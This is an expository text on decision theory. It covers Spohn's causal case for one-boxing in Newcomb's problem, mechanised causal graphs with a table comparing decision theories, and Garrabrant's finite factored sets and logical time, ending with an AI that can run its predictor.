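The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn offers a causal argument for taking one box, and it needs no simulation. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, with the usual reply that nobody can help it if a predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) writes that this reply came to sound self-pitying to him, and he decided that a theory of rationality must be a poor one if its defenders have to make such complaints.

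He approaches Newcomb's problem through Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and the payment depends only on the scan. You would happily be ill for an afternoon for $10,000. But by noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink the toxin. You know this now, so it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to drink it.

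Spohn thinks the puzzle arises because the usual diagrams leave out the decision. They have variables for drinking the toxin and for the result of the scan, but none for the state of mind (the beliefs, desires and resulting intention) that produces the drinking. He adds a variable for this state of mind and calls the result a *reflexive decision graph*. If you make up your mind before midnight, one arrow runs from your decision to the scan and another to what you do at noon. Deciding to drink therefore causes both the payment and the illness, and the payment is worth the illness. Deciding, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

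He draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem, where the player's decision causes the prediction and, later, her act. Every arrow runs forward in time, and a follower of CDT who compares the effects of the two decisions will decide to take one box.

Ellery Eells, whose tickle defence led to taking both boxes, had also included the decision in his diagrams. In them, some unknown earlier condition causes both the decision and the prediction, so a player's knowledge of her own state of mind screens off her act from the prediction. The only difference in Spohn's graph is that the decision itself is the common cause.

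This difference also separates good reasons for abstaining from bad ones in the smoking problem. Spohn agrees that abstaining is pointless if a gene causes the cancer, as in the gum problem. But he imagines another case, in which smoking is harmless and the *desire* to smoke causes cancer. A rational person would then try not to have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. Spohn holds that Newcomb's problem is like this case.

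If the decision is left out of Spohn's graph, as it is in the usual one, the prediction and the act are still correlated, so an arrow between them must replace the missing common cause. Under his general rule, this arrow would run from the earlier event to the later one, from prediction to act. But CDT cuts every arrow into the act, so the link would disappear. Spohn therefore makes an exception and draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow", and it represents the common cause, not backward causation. He defends the exception by arguing that the timing of a decision's side effects makes no difference to the causal structure, so keeping the later ones and discarding the earlier ones would be arbitrary.

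Spohn's account requires the player to decide before the predictor makes its prediction. In the toxin puzzle the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the player may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has gone. Spohn replies that perhaps she was committed to taking one box all along, by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He notes that people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

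Neal objects that assuming an earlier commitment conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a question and reach a quite different answer. In Andy's game, the right graph depends on when he commits. If he was already committed at 7 a.m., his commitment caused both his copy's choice and his own, and Spohn's graph applies. If he decides only at 8 a.m., his decision comes too late to cause his copy's choice at 7:30, and Eells's graph applies. TDT recommends the same choice in both cases, because the output of a computation doesn't have to exist at 7 a.m. for the copy to produce it.

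### A variable for the decision rule

Spohn added a state of mind to the diagram. More generally, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) attaches a second variable to each ordinary variable. This second variable, called its mechanism, determines how the first depends on its causes, and the result is a *mechanised causal graph*. For example, emptying a bucket over the pavement intervenes on whether it is wet, while putting up an awning changes the mechanism, because rain will no longer wet the pavement.

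The mechanism of an agent's act is her *decision rule*, which specifies what she does for each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to her act, and another runs from the rule to the predictor's way of predicting and from there to the prediction. If the rule is physically present in her when the predictor studies her, these are ordinary causal arrows.

MacDermott and colleagues then define each theory by what the agent does to the graph. Followers of CDT and EDT evaluate an act and take account of what they have observed. A follower of FDT sets the whole decision rule and ignores her observations, which makes the theory "updateless". Combining these features in other ways gives six theories:

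| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a program that has the same source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT uses only physical causes in their usual order, yet its followers take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because changing an agent's decision rule before the predictor studies her would change the prediction.

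A model limited to physical causes doesn't lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with the same source code. A computer has translated the code into a separate working version for each program. The source code is the common cause of their behaviour, but altering one working version wouldn't affect the other, so a follower of updateless CDT defects. To cooperate, an agent must imagine the source code translating differently everywhere at once, which MacDermott and colleagues call an intervention on a "logical" variable.

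They also ask how an agent could learn which arrows are correct. A CDT agent could in principle assign acts at random to agents like herself and record what happens. An updateless CDT agent could do the same with decision rules, assigning them before any predictor looks. They conclude that FDT has "an epistemic problem", since nobody can say even in principle how its followers could learn what they need to know. Solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. Until then, they suggest using updateless EDT, which needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

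The graph for updateless CDT should satisfy anyone who objects that a link between player and predictor requires backward causation. But it won't persuade an ordinary follower of CDT to take one box, because her decision rule was already in place when the predictor read it at 7 a.m., and setting it at 8 would mean intervening on the past.

Decision rules also remove a contradiction from some puzzles. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the player to take one box. She follows the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". If the predictor expects one box, she sees the million and takes both. If it expects both, she sees an empty box and takes one. It is wrong every time, so the story's claim that it is accurate can't be true of her. In the diagram, her act and the prediction affect each other, which makes a loop. MacDermott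 and colleagues break the loop by having the prediction depend on her rule instead. The predictor then considers only what she would do on seeing a full box, which her rule determines.

### Copies at two levels of detail

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks such loops are everywhere in decision problems. In *Saving Time*, a short essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he describes agency as a kind of time travel. An agent predicts the consequences of an act and uses that prediction to decide whether to do it, so in a sense the later consequence causes the earlier act.

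Garrabrant says that in Newcomb's problem we want to think of the decision as coming before the filling of the boxes, although physically it comes after. One response is to accept two time orders, one for agents and one for physics. He thinks this is right but not enough. He considers two programs that read each other's code and cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's, and choosing one program's point of view would hide this loop, which he regards as a real part of the situation.

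Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops by distinguishing coarse descriptions from detailed ones. A coarse description of Andy's decision at 8 a.m. is "one box" or "both", while a detailed one records every step his computer took. He wants the coarse version to come before the experimenters fill the box and the detailed version to come after. Similarly, an agent's rough model of the consequences comes before its act, and the actual consequences come later. For the two programs, a proof that they will cooperate comes before either has finished running.

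Pearl's diagrams don't allow this. The full record determines the coarse fact, so the natural arrow runs from the record to the coarse fact, which puts the coarse fact later. If we reverse the arrow, we can add a second copy of the coarse fact, worked out from the finished record. The two copies always have the same value, so swapping them wouldn't change any prediction, and we can't use probabilities to tell which is the early one.

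In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant traces the difficulty to treating variables as things. In a causal diagram, it makes sense to ask whether Y depends on X or on an exact copy of X. Garrabrant thinks a variable is only the information it carries, so the question has no answer.

### Time order without arrows

His alternative, set out in the series *Finite Factored Sets*, starts from a finite set of possibilities with no arrows between them. A *partition* divides the set into parts that don't overlap, and amounts to a question that has one answer in each possibility. A *factorization* is a collection of such questions, called *factors*, each with at least two possible answers. Every combination of answers must pick out exactly one possibility. For example, the squares of a chessboard have a factorization into "which row?" and "which column?".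 A *factored set* is a set together with one factorization of it.

Garrabrant defines time order using the factors:

- The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its value.
- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable comes *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also includes something more.

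These definitions give the order that Pearl's diagrams couldn't. Whatever determines the full record of Andy's computation also determines the coarse fact about which boxes he takes. So the history of the coarse fact is part of the history of the record, and the coarse fact can't come later than the record.

The definitions also let us infer from their probabilities alone which of two variables came first. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, and let "X xor Y" be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

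| X | Y | X xor Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |

X and X xor Y are each 0 in 10% of cases. Both are 0 in 1% of cases, which is 10% × 10%, and the other three rows work the same way, so X and X xor Y are independent. X and Y are dependent, because Y is 0 in 82% of cases, and independence would make them both 0 in 8.2% of cases instead of 1%.

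The argument that X comes before Y has four steps.

1. X and X xor Y are independent. Assume this is no coincidence, so that their histories share no factor.
2. Anyone who knows Y and X xor Y can work out X. Every factor in X's history must therefore be in the history of Y or of X xor Y.
3. None of them is in the history of X xor Y, so they are all in Y's. X comes before Y.
4. By the same reasoning, the history of X xor Y is also contained in Y's. It has at least one factor, because X xor Y isn't constant, and X's history lacks that factor. X therefore comes strictly before Y.

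The conclusion makes sense if we imagine how the numbers might arise. Suppose something sets X first, and an unreliable process then produces Y by flipping X 90% of the time. The flipping rate is the same for both values of X. If Y came first, X would have to differ from it about 99% of the time when Y is 0 and 50% of the time when Y is 1, and these two rates would need exactly the right values to make X and X xor Y independent. Pearl's method can't distinguish these explanations, because an arrow in either direction explains the correlation between X and Y.

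In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant uses the same structure to ask which concepts are basic. In his example, each object has the number 0 or 1 and is blue or green. The objects could also be described by number and "grue", which covers green 0s and blue 1s. If number and colour are independent, number and grue will usually be correlated. Combining number and grue with xor gives back colour, which is independent of number, and this suggests that colour is more basic than grue.

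The argument can fail at its first step. If X and Y are tosses of two fair coins, each of the four rows has a probability of 25%, and X is independent both of Y and of X xor Y. If we treat both facts as orthogonality, X's history must lie inside Y's and also share nothing with it. X's history would then be empty, which would make X constant, and it isn't. Garrabrant accepts that his framework treats probabilities such as a half as special coincidences, and that Pearl's has the same difficulty. He has suggested adding rules about symmetry to address it. The set of possibilities must also be finite. In an infinite string of digits, any tail is enough to tell whether the string contains finitely many ones, so there is no smallest set of factors to serve as the history.

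A more serious limit for TDT is that the framework can't yet represent uncertainty about logic. In every consistent possibility, 678 × 987 is 669186, so the question "what is the product?" has only one answer and its history is empty. That puts the question before everything and makes it orthogonal to everything, including itself. But the observer of the two calculators needs to consider a case where the product is 669168. She could add such impossible cases to the set, but the theory doesn't specify which ones to add or what their factors are. She also can't learn the order from data, because Garrabrant's method works best with a trial that someone can repeat many times, and a multiplication gives the same answer each time.

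Garrabrant hopes that factored sets will replace diagrams in models of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He and several colleagues have since developed them into factored space models, which relate variables at different levels of detail. These models still start from a space of consistent possibilities, so they don't provide the missing account of logic.

### An agent that can run its predictor

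Garrabrant says the ordinary Newcomb's problem contains no real loop. If the predictor is always right and the player can't see how it works, the filling of the box and her choice both depend on a single fact, what she does. That fact has one position in logical time, the order in which facts about computations become known. The problem looks like a loop only because the decision and the filling come in one order in logical time and the opposite order in physical time.

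Real loops appear when the player can simulate the predictor. Suppose the predictor is a short program that examines the player's code, and the player is an AI with enough time to run that program before choosing. Its choice can now depend on the prediction, which depends on its choice. Its designers might give it one of three plans:

- *Run the predictor, then take whatever pays more given what is in the box.* The AI takes both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can see this from the code without following every step, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the AI gets $1,000.
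- *Take one box without running the predictor.* The predictor can see this too, and the AI gets $1,000,000.
- *Run the predictor, then do the opposite of what it predicts.* No prediction can be right.

The AI does worse under the first plan because it works out the prediction before it decides. The same thing happened to the agent that foresaw that its opponent would write 9 and had to settle for 1. The AI is in much the same position as a player who sees a million dollars in a transparent box, except that it learned about the money by thinking. An agent that follows an updateless theory such as UDT can refuse to update on its observations, but here it has made no observation to ignore.

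One proposal has the agent choose its policy early in logical time, before it has worked out the prediction. With logical induction, it could use the market's prices from an early stage. Those prices can already reflect the predictor's good record, even if the predictor uses more powerful axioms than the market has learned by then. If the agent stops too soon, it may know too little to see that taking one box is a good policy, but if it goes on too long, it will know what is in the box. Garrabrant says in the MIRI essay that we don't understand where logical time comes from or how an agent could learn it, and he sets that problem aside to work on the loops.

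His distinction between coarse and detailed descriptions does help explain what the AI finds when it runs the predictor. The AI's computation can't contain a complete record of itself, so the prediction the AI finds can only be a summary, such as "it takes one box". The summary can come before the box is filled and the full record after. Under the third plan, however, the AI reads the summary and then makes it false. An early fact about what the AI will do is available to the predictor only if the AI wouldn't act against it after learning it.
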